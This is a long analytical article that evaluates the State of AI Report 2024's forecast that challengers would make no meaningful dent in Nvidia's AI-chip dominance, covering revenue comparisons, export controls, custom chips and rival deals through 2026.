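# The State of AI Report's 2024 prediction that challengers would not dent Nvidia's position

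## What the report predicted in October 2024, and why

The State of AI Report is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence, published as a long slide deck since 2018. Its editor is Nathan Benaich, the founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich and his colleagues grade in the following edition. The seventh edition, *State of AI Report 2024*, came out on 10 October 2024. In its sixth prediction, Benaich and his co-author Alex Chalmers expected competitors to make no real difference over the coming year to the position of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and they graded it a hit in the 2025 edition. Since most advanced AI runs on a few kinds of chip, this was also a forecast about how concentrated the supply of AI hardware would remain.

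### The authors and their interests

Benaich started the report with Ian Hogarth, a fellow investor who later left to lead the UK government's AI Safety Taskforce. Staff at Air Street have produced it since 2023, Benaich wrote in Air Street Press, the firm's online publication. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, called the report "magisterial".

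*About the State of AI*, a page on the report's website, presents the publication as independent, but its authors invest in the industry they describe. On a slide near the end of the 2024 deck, they declared conflicts of interest as investors in or advisers to companies whose work they cite, and referred readers to Air Street Capital's portfolio page. That page lists Graphcore, a British AI chip designer that competes with Nvidia, and Lambda, a cloud company that appears in the slides as a builder of large Nvidia clusters. These interests are opposed, and they do not appear to have favored one forecast over another.

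### Chips, software and links

An accelerator is a chip that quickly does the parallel arithmetic AI models require. The most widely used kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Chipmakers first built GPUs to draw computer graphics, and researchers adopted them for neural networks from about 2012. Nvidia's main GPU for AI in 2024 was the H100, and its successors belonged to the Blackwell family.

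Accelerators are used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Training a large model is the harder job for the hardware, because thousands of chips must work on one problem for weeks and constantly exchange results. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, and over 54 days of that training the job was interrupted an average of 8.6 times a day. Inference splits more easily into separate requests, each of which needs far fewer chips.

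Nvidia's software and networking protected its position, as did the speed of its chips. Developers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, so a customer who switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest their code. ABI Research's *Is NVIDIA's AI Dominance in High-Performance Computing Being Challenged?* calls this a "walled garden". Nvidia also sells NVLink, which connects GPUs within a server, and InfiniBand, which connects servers into a cluster. Slow links leave expensive chips idle during training, so a rival needs a comparable network as well as a fast chip.

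### The wording of the prediction

Prediction 6 reads in full:

> Challengers fail to make any meaningful dent in NVIDIA's market position.

The heading above the list sets a deadline of twelve months. The prediction itself contains no number and does not define "market position", which could mean Nvidia's share of accelerator sales, its share of the chips in use, its profit margins or its value on the stock market. These can move in different directions. If Nvidia's share of sales fell from 85% to 80% while the market doubled, its revenue would rise by 88%, and readers could disagree about whether its position had been dented. Benaich and Chalmers also did not say who the challengers were. Their slides cover established chipmakers, startups and large buyers that design custom chips for their own use, so it seems fair to count all of them.

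Other predictions on the same list were more specific. The first required an investment of at least $10 billion from a sovereign state in a large US lab, followed by a national security review. On its page about forecast accuracy, the State of AI Report promises "a named event, a threshold, a deadline" for every prediction. Prediction 6 has only the deadline. The same page warns, "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." A forecast that the market leader will still lead in a year comes close to that. It was cautious even compared with what commentators were saying at the time. Doug Clinton of Deepwater Asset Management, quoted in July 2024 in Rogelberg's *Nvidia’s market cap will soar to $50 trillion*, put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at over 80% and thought it could stay dominant for three to five years.

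The loose wording may be partly a response to earlier misses, though this is a guess. Air Street had long believed that challengers could not overcome CUDA and the stock of Nvidia GPUs already in use, and it had made dated predictions based on that belief. In 2021 it predicted a wave of consolidation in which a large technology or semiconductor company would buy at least one of five named AI chip startups. In 2022 it predicted that a prominent chip startup would close or sell for less than half its latest valuation. Air Street graded both as misses in the scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. Prediction 6 rests on the same belief about Nvidia's strength but does not require any challenger to fail by a given date.

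### The case in the slides

On the day of publication, Benaich wrote in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) that new challengers, late software spending by Nvidia's old rivals and restrictions on Nvidia's business in China had all "failed to leave a scratch". The prediction extended this judgment by a year. The supporting evidence is on slides 86 to 101 of the deck.

The first reason was demand. Benaich and Chalmers wrote that every major lab depended on Nvidia for its hardware. In June 2024 the company's stock market value reached $3 trillion, which only two other US companies, Microsoft and Apple, had reached before. Buyers were already ordering the next generation. The slides put Microsoft's purchases of GB200 systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose processor, at between 700,000 and 1.4 million, Google's at 400,000 and those of Amazon's cloud division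 at 360,000. All three companies were also developing their own chips, so their orders are better evidence of Nvidia's strong position than orders from customers with no alternative. Nvidia had also shortened the time between its data center GPUs, so a competitor that caught up with the H100 would soon have to catch up with Blackwell.

AMD and Intel, the established chipmakers, had begun to spend on software. AMD was promoting ROCm, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, to open-source developers. Neither company had a compelling alternative to Nvidia's networking products. AMD hoped its planned $4.9 billion purchase of ZT Systems, a server builder, would help. Intel's hardware sales were falling.

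The slide on custom chips is the weakest part of the case because it does not deal with the threat from Google's accelerator, the TPU. Benaich and Chalmers argued that the big technology companies wanted at least to improve their bargaining power with Nvidia, and that their chips "aren't tackling the most challenging workloads". Meta fits this description. It used its second in-house accelerator to rank and recommend content, although it planned to extend the chip to training generative models. OpenAI had only hired from Google's chip team and talked to the chip designer Broadcom. For Google, however, the slide's example is Axion, a general-purpose processor that does not compete with Nvidia's GPUs, and the TPU gets only a passing mention.

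The State of AI Report said two of the startups showed signs of traction. Cerebras makes a processor the size of an entire silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut many separate chips. It had filed to go public, with revenue of $136 million for the first half of 2024, more than fifteen times that of a year earlier. But 87% of that revenue came from G42, a technology group backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, leaving about $18 million from all other customers. Groq, which designs chips for inference only, had raised $640 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion.

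Cerebras and Groq both promoted their speed, and both had begun to run models on their own chips and charge for the output. This was a sensible way around CUDA, because a customer who sends a question to a model over the internet doesn't have to rewrite any code or care which chip produces the answer. But it also meant the two startups now had to compete with the cloud companies for business.

Graphcore had fared worse, and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought it in 2024 for a rumored $600 million to $700 million. Benaich and Chalmers thought its processor was sophisticated but often poorly suited to generative AI. The report had predicted this sort of event in 2021 and 2022, but the sale came too late to fulfill either prediction.

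### What $6 billion would have bought

The most striking slide compares two ways of betting on AI chips. Benaich and Chalmers added up the money that investors had put into AI chip challengers since 2016 and reached $6 billion. They then asked what the same money would have become if each investor had bought Nvidia stock on the same day instead. For each investment the sum is:

value = amount invested × (Nvidia's share price on 9 October 2024 ÷ its share price on the day of the investment)

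If the money invested in the challengers had gone into Nvidia stock instead, it would have grown to $120 billion, or 20 times the amount invested. The actual stakes in the challengers were worth $31 billion, about five times the amount invested.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the prediction than it looks. The startups' fivefold return suggests that investors still expected some of them to win substantial business. Nvidia's total is also based on shares that trade every day, while a private startup's value usually rests on the price that a few investors paid in its last funding round. The only challengers in the comparison are startups, so it leaves out whatever Google and Amazon spent on custom chips. Finally, investors who bought Nvidia in 2016 gained from an AI boom that few people had priced in, and those past gains don't show how the company's market share would change between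 October 2024 and October 2025.

### Exceptions and skeptics

On slide 88, Benaich and Chalmers named three things that could prove their view wrong: regulatory intervention, a change in research paradigm, and supply constraints. Apart from these, they wrote, "NVIDIA's position seems unassailable".

All three were plausible at the time. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the French competition authority was preparing charges against Nvidia and that the US Department of Justice was investigating the company. Supply was also a concern because manufacturing problems had delayed Blackwell, although Nvidia still expected several billion dollars of revenue from it by the end of the year.

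The research paradigm was arguably changing already. The report's leading research story was o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step and so uses more computing power on each answer. If AI developers shifted spending from training toward inference, Groq and Cerebras could benefit, because Groq had designed its chips for inference and Cerebras was now selling an inference service. But the shift would also raise demand for accelerators generally, including Nvidia's, so its effect on Nvidia's position was hard to predict.

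Prediction 6 includes none of these conditions. If a shortage of Blackwell chips had sent large customers to AMD, the prediction as published would have been wrong.

Slide 90 describes skeptics who doubted that Nvidia's rise would last. They pointed out that GPUs were no longer so scarce and that only a few companies earned reliable revenue from AI products. They also doubted that even the big technology companies' construction plans could justify Nvidia's valuation. The slide's text doesn't name them, but Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* makes a similar argument. It doubles Nvidia's forecast annual revenue because GPUs account for about half the cost of an AI data center, then doubles the result to leave a 50% gross margin for the businesses that buy the computing power. The answer was $600 billion, which implies Nvidia revenue of about $150 billion a year.

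Benaich and Chalmers countered the skeptics by citing James Anderson, an early Tesla investor who had said that Nvidia could be worth "double-digit trillions" in a decade. Anderson was more careful than the slide suggests, calling this a possibility that depended on Nvidia keeping its lead. According to Rogelberg, he put the odds of a valuation of about $49 trillion at 10% to 15%. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, did not think Nvidia could plausibly grow enough to justify its price.

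This dispute is less relevant to prediction 6 than its place in the deck suggests. The skeptics on the slide doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the chips. If they were right, Nvidia's shares could halve even if no challenger gained a customer.

### A shrinking lead in research papers

The best evidence against the prediction came from Air Street's own data. According to its State of AI Report page, the Compute Index, which Air Street compiles with the research search company Zeta Alpha, counts the AI papers that cite particular chips. In the 2023 edition, papers citing Nvidia chips outnumbered those citing all rival chips together by 19 to 1. On slide 93 of the 2024 deck, the ratio was 11 to 1. The ratio fell partly because papers using Google's TPUs grew by 522%, although papers using Nvidia chips still outnumbered them by 34 to 1. Papers using Huawei's Ascend 910 grew by 353%,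 and those using the larger startups' chips grew by 61%.

The fall in Nvidia's lead from 19:1 to 11:1 looks more or less serious depending on whose share is measured. Nvidia's share fell by about three percentage points, from 95% to just under 92%, while its rivals' combined share grew by two thirds, from 5% to just over 8%.

In its notes on an earlier release of the index, Air Street treats such counts as an early sign of what industry will use, and adds that almost all papers using startup chips have an author from the startup (Air Street Press, 2024). Those papers are therefore poor evidence of outside demand. Counting papers also gives a student's single GPU the same weight as a cluster of 100,000, and the largest AI labs had cut back on publishing.

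Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* shows in its final figures for the year that the lead narrowed a little further, to about 10 to 1. Nvidia's chips appeared in 44,389 papers and AMD's in 264. TPUs appeared in 1,702, up from 167 in 2023.

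## The forecast year and the 2025 verdict

The forecast year ran from 10 October 2024 to 9 October 2025, when Benaich published the next edition. Nvidia's data center revenue rose in every quarter of that year. Some rivals grew quickly too, but they started so far behind that the gap in dollars widened.

### Sales at Nvidia and its rivals

Company results are the best evidence of whether challengers dented Nvidia's position, though the companies do not all report the same thing. Nvidia reports revenue for its data center business, which sells accelerators and the networking equipment that connects them. Broadcom, which helps Google and Meta develop custom chips, reports AI revenue that also combines accelerators and networking. Broadcom's quarters end about a week after Nvidia's.

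| Nvidia quarter ending | Nvidia data center revenue | Broadcom AI revenue | Broadcom as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2024 | $30.8 billion | $3.7 billion | 12% |
| 26 January 2025 | $35.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 12% |
| 27 April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $4.4 billion (forecast) | 11% |
| 27 July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $5.2 billion | 13% |
| 26 October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $6.5 billion | 13% |

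The first two Nvidia figures come from ABC News' *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips* and Data Center Dynamics, and the others come from Nvidia's releases. Fortune (2025) reported Broadcom's $4.1 billion and its forecast of $4.4 billion for the following quarter. Broadcom (2025) announced the $5.2 billion in September. In its next results, it reported AI chip revenue of $6.5 billion, up 74% from a year earlier, which implies the $3.7 billion in the top row. Both companies published their autumn 2025 figures after the verdict, so Benaich could not have used them.

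By autumn 2025 Broadcom was growing faster than Nvidia, at 74% against 66%. But Nvidia had added about $20 billion to its quarterly revenue in a year, and Broadcom less than $3 billion. At those growth rates, Broadcom would need more than 40 years to catch up.

AMD is harder to compare because it does not disclose its GPU revenue separately, as TechSpot notes. In 2024, AMD reported more than $5 billion from Instinct, its line of AI accelerators. Nvidia's data center revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2025 was $115.2 billion, roughly 23 times as much. AMD's quarterly figures cover its whole data center segment, which also sells EPYC server processors. The segment brought in $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics, and $3.9 billion in the fourth. Analysts had expected $4.1 billion for the fourth quarter, Barchart reported.

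Intel included its Gaudi accelerators in the results of its data center and AI group. The whole group, including server processors, had revenue of $3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024, so Gaudi's sales must have been small compared with Nvidia's. By autumn 2025, Intel was also Nvidia's partner under an agreement to develop several generations of data center and PC products that use Nvidia's NVLink.

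The next table compares the last full quarter each company had reported before the verdict with the same quarter a year earlier. The earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates the companies published.

| | Mid-2024 quarter | Mid-2025 quarter | Growth | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data center | $26.3 billion | $41.1 billion | 56% | $14.8 billion |
| Broadcom AI | $3.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 63% | $2.0 billion |
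| AMD data center segment | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion | 14% | $0.4 billion |

AMD sold the most direct substitute for Nvidia's GPUs, but HotHardware's *AMD Posts Record Q2 Earnings* attributes its $0.4 billion of growth in the second quarter of 2025 primarily to EPYC CPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts the company's AI revenue had fallen from a year earlier.

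Competition might also have affected Nvidia's profit margins, because a supplier that fears losing customers often cuts its prices. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, fell slightly, from 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 to 73.4% a year later. New products can also lower margins, so the fall may not have been due to competition.

### Export limits on the H20

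Benaich and Chalmers had acknowledged that regulation, a change in research paradigm or supply constraints might upset their forecast. All three came up during the year, and regulation hurt Nvidia's sales most directly.

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator mainly for China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a license to export the chip there. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter before the new rule, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, and its gross margin fell to 60.5% from 73.0% in the previous quarter. It warned investors that it would lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter.

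In the next quarter Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China, though it sold about $650 million of them elsewhere (NVIDIA, 2025). Total data center revenue still rose by 5%. Excluding the H20, it rose by 17%, from about $34.5 billion to $40.5 billion. Buyers outside China spent enough to cover the loss of a product line that had supplied more than a tenth of data center revenue.

The restrictions did not help AMD, Nvidia's nearest US rival, either, because they also covered the MI308, AMD's accelerator for China. They could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales without moving customers to AMD. AMD (2025) reported about $800 million in related charges for the second quarter of 2025, equal to about 25% of its data center revenue. Nvidia's earlier charge was about 12% of its data center revenue.

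In August the Trump administration announced a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of that month the government had published no regulation to implement it. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in a quarter if the political problems were resolved. The problems persisted, and H20 sales were insignificant in the quarter to October.

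A forecast about China alone would have been much harder to judge correct. Sales of Nvidia's main product for that market had fallen from billions of dollars a quarter to nothing, which left Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei with less competition at home. But a US government decision caused that fall, and prediction 6 was about what challengers would do.

### DeepSeek and the reasoning models

The research paradigm did change during the year. Semafor (2025) describes the wide adoption of test-time compute, the approach behind OpenAI's o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models all used it, as did R1, an open model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025.

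R1 alarmed investors because it reportedly cost only about $5 million to train, yet scored above o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. If a lab could build a leading model for so little, the large technology companies might not need the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they had on order. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

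Air Street Press (2025) later called this reaction overblown. It argued that investors had missed the details of what the $5 million covered, and that labs respond to cheaper training runs by doing more of them, which increases total demand for chips. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

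Nvidia's sales fit the second reason but do not prove it. Data center revenue grew in each of the three quarters after the sell-off, but customers had ordered many of those chips long before they heard of R1. The revenue figures therefore don't show how much demand would have grown without R1.

DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia GPUs, which counts against reading R1 as a threat from challengers. R1 raised doubts about how many accelerators the world would need, and a fall in that number would have hurt AMD and Broadcom too.

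Reasoning models also did not move customers away from Nvidia on any visible scale. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, presented them as a new source of demand. In Nvidia's results, published a month after the sell-off, he said that more computing power for "long thinking" makes answers smarter, just as more for training makes models smarter. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia's later sales were at least consistent with new demand from reasoning models. The inference startups Groq and Cerebras remained too small to affect the comparison.

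### The move to Blackwell

A failed Blackwell launch would have given rivals their best opening. In November 2024 Nvidia was still preparing to start production shipments of the delayed GPUs. It then sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter to January 2025. By April, RTTNews reported, Blackwell contributed nearly 70% of data center computing revenue, and the move from the older Hopper generation, which included the H100, was almost complete.

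Supply still stayed tight. NVIDIA (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out" when it announced its results for the quarter to October 2025. A shortage at Nvidia should push some buyers toward its competitors, but AMD was in a poor position to serve them. It had lost its sales in China and was partway between two product generations, and it expected the newer MI350 chips to bring growth only in the second half of 2025. That growth came, and AMD reported record data center revenue of $5.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which began just before the forecast year ended.

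Blackwell also increased sales of Nvidia's networking equipment, because the company sells the chips in large connected systems. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* splits the $51.2 billion for the quarter to October into $43.0 billion from computing, up 56%, and $8.2 billion from networking, up 162%. Nvidia's networking business was therefore larger than Broadcom's entire AI business, and its accelerator sales grew more slowly than the headline 66%.

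### Research papers and startup investments

Air Street's own Compute Index, however, showed Nvidia's share of AI papers that name an accelerator falling from a peak of 94% in 2023 to 91% in 2024. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) projected that Nvidia chips would appear in 38,735 of about 43,300 papers in 2025, or just under 90%.

The number of papers using rival chips hardly changed between 2024 and the 2025 projection. Nvidia's share slipped because fewer papers cited its chips. Air Street attributed this decline mainly to timing, since research begun on new clusters in late 2024 would not appear until late 2025. It also suggested that big labs were publishing less and that researchers who rent computing power often don't say which chip they used. These explanations are plausible, but the 2025 totals are projections from papers published by 1 June.

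Papers using AMD chips were on course to almost double, but would still make up little more than 1% of the total. Their subject matters more than their number, because papers using AMD's MI300 were far more likely than average to be about large language models, the most commercially important use of accelerators. Papers using startup chips were on course to reach 695, up 19%.

The index is misleading for Google's TPU. It shows a slight decline in papers during 2025, after a tenfold rise the year before, while Broadcom's revenue from custom chips and AI networking grew by more than 60%. Companies that build chips for their own products have little reason to write papers about them, so a count of papers may miss the kind of challenger that was growing fastest.

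Air Street also updated its comparison between investing in Nvidia's challengers and buying Nvidia stock on the same dates. By October 2025, the money would have grown twelvefold in Nvidia and twofold in the challengers, compared with about 20 and 5 times a year earlier. Both multiples may have fallen partly because newer investments have had less time to grow. Nvidia's advantage still widened, from about four times the challengers' multiple to six times. The comparison still covers only startups.

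### The verdict

In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) and his team scored the previous year's ten predictions as five hits, two partials and three misses. They counted the Nvidia prediction as a hit because "NVIDIA remains dominant; competitors fail to take significant share."

This verdict seems right based on the revenue figures, but the reason given for it is weak because it mostly repeats the prediction. It includes no market share, revenue figure or named competitor. By contrast, the same scorecard gives figures for a prediction it marks as a miss, that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. It reports $3 billion of investment in 2025, up from $1.4 billion.

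This matters because the State of AI Report grades its own predictions. Its page on forecast accuracy acknowledges this and offers the published justifications as a safeguard, since a reader who finds a grade too generous should have "the evidence to disagree". For the Nvidia prediction, that reader would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

The grading scale makes the vague wording more of a problem. A partial is for a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that events did not quite reach. Prediction 6 has no such condition. If AMD had doubled its share of accelerator sales, the graders could have recorded a miss, or decided that the dent was not "meaningful" and recorded a full hit.

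Only days before the verdict, OpenAI and AMD announced an agreement for future purchases. A grader could reasonably ignore it when judging the past year's sales, but the prediction would have been harder to grade if "market position" included future orders.

The authors may partly agree that the accuracy page's warning about predicting nothing unusual applies to this hit. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a list of successes that "anticipated a change", omits the Nvidia hit but includes a prediction about opposition to data centers that was graded only partial.

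### The record on hardware

A reader might still give Benaich and Chalmers extra credit because Air Street has often been wrong about hardware. Of its eight graded hardware predictions from 2018 to 2024, three were hits, one was a partial and four were misses. Counting the partial as half a hit, that is a 44% success rate, compared with 57% for all the report's graded forecasts.

The misses have something in common. Each required a definite change within a year:

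- In 2018, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers was to become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China.
- In 2021, the stock market value of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, was to reach $500 billion. It was about $165 billion when the authors graded the call.
- The 2021 and 2022 calls on chip startups failed because the authors found no announced takeover in the first year and only markdowns in the second.

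Two of the three hits were predictions that something would not happen. One was the Nvidia call. The other, from 2020, was that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, which was much more specific because it concerned a single deal with a known outcome. The third hit, from 2023, was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips. According to the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy page's promise never to edit the original wording.

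Eight predictions are too few to support much of a conclusion. But the record does not make the correct Nvidia prediction more impressive, since the earlier predictions failed because they named events and dates, and prediction 6 names no event. The two failed predictions about startups suggest that Air Street underestimated how long weak competitors could survive.

### A version with a number

Benaich and Chalmers could have made the call testable with figures that were already public in October 2024. For instance, they could have predicted that Nvidia's share of the three revenue lines in the second table would not fall by more than five percentage points over the year:

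share = Nvidia data center ÷ (Nvidia data center + Broadcom AI + AMD data center)

Nvidia's share rose from 81.4% in mid-2024 ($26.3 billion of $32.3 billion) to 83.0% in mid-2025 ($41.1 billion of $49.5 billion). The prediction would have passed comfortably, even though the formula counts all of AMD's server processors as if they competed with Nvidia's GPUs. For it to fail, Broadcom and AMD would have needed combined revenue of about $12.7 billion in the mid-2025 quarter, about 50% more than they had.

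This measure leaves out Huawei and custom chips made without Broadcom's help, such as Amazon's. It may also underweight custom chips, because they cost buyers less than Nvidia's, so a dollar spent on them can buy more computing power. A threshold based on installed computing power might be a harder test.

A threshold based on research papers would have given the opposite result. If the State of AI Report had predicted that Nvidia would stay above 90% in its Compute Index, the June 2025 projection of 89.5% would have put that prediction on course for a narrow miss.

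## Rival chips and Nvidia's growth since October 2025

OpenAI and AMD announced their agreement days before the verdict, and others followed. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed larger orders for rival chips than for Nvidia's. Nvidia's revenue doubled anyway, because its rivals had only begun to deliver the chips they had sold.

Labs and chipmakers usually state the size of these orders in gigawatts of electrical power that the chips will draw when running. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A supplier earns revenue only as it ships the chips, which can be years after the announcement, so contracted capacity is a poor guide to current sales.

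### AMD's large customers

OpenAI agreed on 6 October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD also issued OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price (AMD, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*, the warrant covers up to 160 million shares, almost a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI receives the right in stages as its purchases grow, if it meets technical and commercial milestones and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, up to $600.

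The warrant is in effect a discount that AMD gives in stock. At $600 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. Meta also agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD over five years, and Parameter's *AMD lands biggest AI deal yet with Meta Platforms* values that order at over $100 billion. AMD could therefore end up giving OpenAI stock worth nearly as much as the chips OpenAI buys. AMD's existing shareholders would have gained by then, since the full grant depends on the higher share price. But Meta obtained similar warrants for up to 10% of AMD, and a supplier that offers two customers a tenth of its stock each is in a weak bargaining position.

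In AMD's next big deal, the supplier would get a stake in the customer. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027, and AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (AMD, 2026). Nvidia also finances customers this way. It owns nearly 13% of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs.

These three customers have agreed to take up to 14 gigawatts from AMD, and deliveries have just begun. In November, Lisa Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping its MI455X GPU in volume during the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had switched on their first Helios racks, the large connected systems that AMD sells against Nvidia's, as Kovar reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). Meta was still testing its first systems, according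 to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. AMD and its customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts in 2027.

AMD has earned much less than the contracts might suggest. Its data center segment, which also sells server processors, brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AMD expected its AI business to overtake server processors only in the fourth quarter, according to a Chinese transcript of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AI sales in the third quarter were therefore less than half of the segment's revenue, or under $4.3 billion.

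### Custom chips from Google, Amazon and OpenAI

Benaich and Chalmers mentioned Google's TPU only in passing in 2024, when Google used the chip mostly for its own products. By November 2026 it had almost 100 outside customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, according to 郑's *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic has contracted for 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, about 3.5 of which Broadcom will supply, according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026). This followed an October 2025 agreement for "well over a gigawatt" of TPU capacity from Google's cloud business.

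Amazon's main custom chip is Trainium, and Anthropic is a large customer. The State of AI Report puts Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, at roughly 500,000 to 1 million Trainium2 chips. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity from the next two generations of Trainium, as part of a $100 billion expansion of its cloud contract with Amazon.

OpenAI is also designing an accelerator with Broadcom. The two companies plan to deploy 10 gigawatts by 2029, but in October 2025 they signed only a term sheet, which outlines a deal before the full contract. By mid-2026 the chip had not shipped in volume. Microsoft released its Maia 300 accelerator in October 2026 and plans to deploy several gigawatts starting in 2027. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this the company's biggest bet yet on its own chips.

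Revenue from custom chips is hard to measure because much of their value never appears as chip sales. Google doesn't record a sale when it runs its own models on TPUs. When customers rent TPUs or Trainium chips, Google and Amazon count the payments as cloud revenue, along with storage and other services. Broadcom's AI revenue is the closest thing to a sales figure for TPUs, but it also includes networking and other customers' chips. A comparison of chip sales will therefore tend to understate the size of these challengers.

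### Groq and Cerebras

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) states that Nvidia acquired the inference startup Groq in December 2025. Groq, however, announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its inference technology, and that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other employees were moving to Nvidia. Groq said it would stay independent under a new chief executive and keep its cloud service running.

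Those terms make "acquired" the wrong word, though the effect on competition may be similar. Groq can still license its technology to other companies, but it has lost many of the people best able to improve that technology, and Nvidia can now use the design that was supposed to give Groq an advantage in inference. The State of AI Report's earlier predictions about startups required a sale or a collapse, so a license combined with a transfer of staff would have been hard to grade under either.

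Cerebras still competes and has found customers beyond G42, the Abu Dhabi group that once supplied most of its revenue. In January 2026 OpenAI contracted for 750 megawatts of its wafer-sized processors. 郑 reports that Cerebras added Microsoft as a customer and made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, after a loss a year earlier. Cerebras is also working with AMD to combine its processors with AMD's Helios systems for very fast inference. These are real gains for a startup, but 750 megawatts is less than 3% of the 26 gigawatts that OpenAI had contracted from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD by mid-2026.

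AMD is buying Taalas, another startup that makes specialized inference chips, and expects to complete the purchase by the end of the year. If it does, the two largest GPU makers will have gained much of the technology or staff of two startups with distinctive approaches to inference.

### Why a large lab can leave CUDA

Most of these orders come from a few companies. For everyone else, rewriting code built on CUDA is still a serious obstacle, even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster, as Koh explained in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026).

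The cost of switching depends mainly on how much different software a customer has to rewrite and test, and the benefit depends on how much computing it does. A lab like Anthropic runs a small number of programs on an enormous number of chips. It can pay a team of engineers to adapt its training and inference code once, then spread the expense over every chip it uses. The time needed to recover the cost is:

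payback time = cost of porting ÷ (annual spending on computing × fraction saved)

As an invented example, suppose that porting costs $50 million and the new chips are 20% cheaper to use. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves $2 billion a year and recovers the porting cost in about nine days. A company that spends $5 million a year saves only $1 million a year. Even if its simpler code costs a tenth as much to port, it needs five years to recover that cost, and by then it will probably want newer chips.

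A large lab whose models run on TPUs, Trainium and AMD GPUs also gains bargaining power, because it can credibly threaten to buy less from Nvidia. The threat may help the lab even if it never carries it out.

AI coding tools could extend this option to smaller buyers. On AMD's November call, Su said one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get the company's latest model running on AMD's MI355X racks in a weekend, with strong performance. If porting becomes that quick, the calculation above changes for almost everyone. But the example comes from a supplier describing its customer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* also reports that Anthropic was already using MI355X chips. An engineer at a company with no AMD experience and less familiar code might need much longer.

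Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's large-scale computing business, said in March that a chip built for a single model could be efficient, but the model would be fixed in the hardware and could not be optimized further. Programmable GPUs keep getting faster through software updates after a customer has bought them. This is a good argument against extreme specialization, but it is weaker against TPUs and Trainium, which customers can program to run new models.

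### The contract figures

Air Street added up the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in gigawatts by mid-2026:

| Contracted gigawatts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Broadcom (OpenAI's own chip) | 10 | – | 10 |
| AMD | 6 | – | 6 |
| Google TPU | – | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Nvidia's share | 38% | 17% | 34% |

In October 2024, Benaich and Chalmers wrote that every major lab depended on Nvidia for its hardware. By these figures, two of the most important labs planned to get about two thirds of their future computing power elsewhere.

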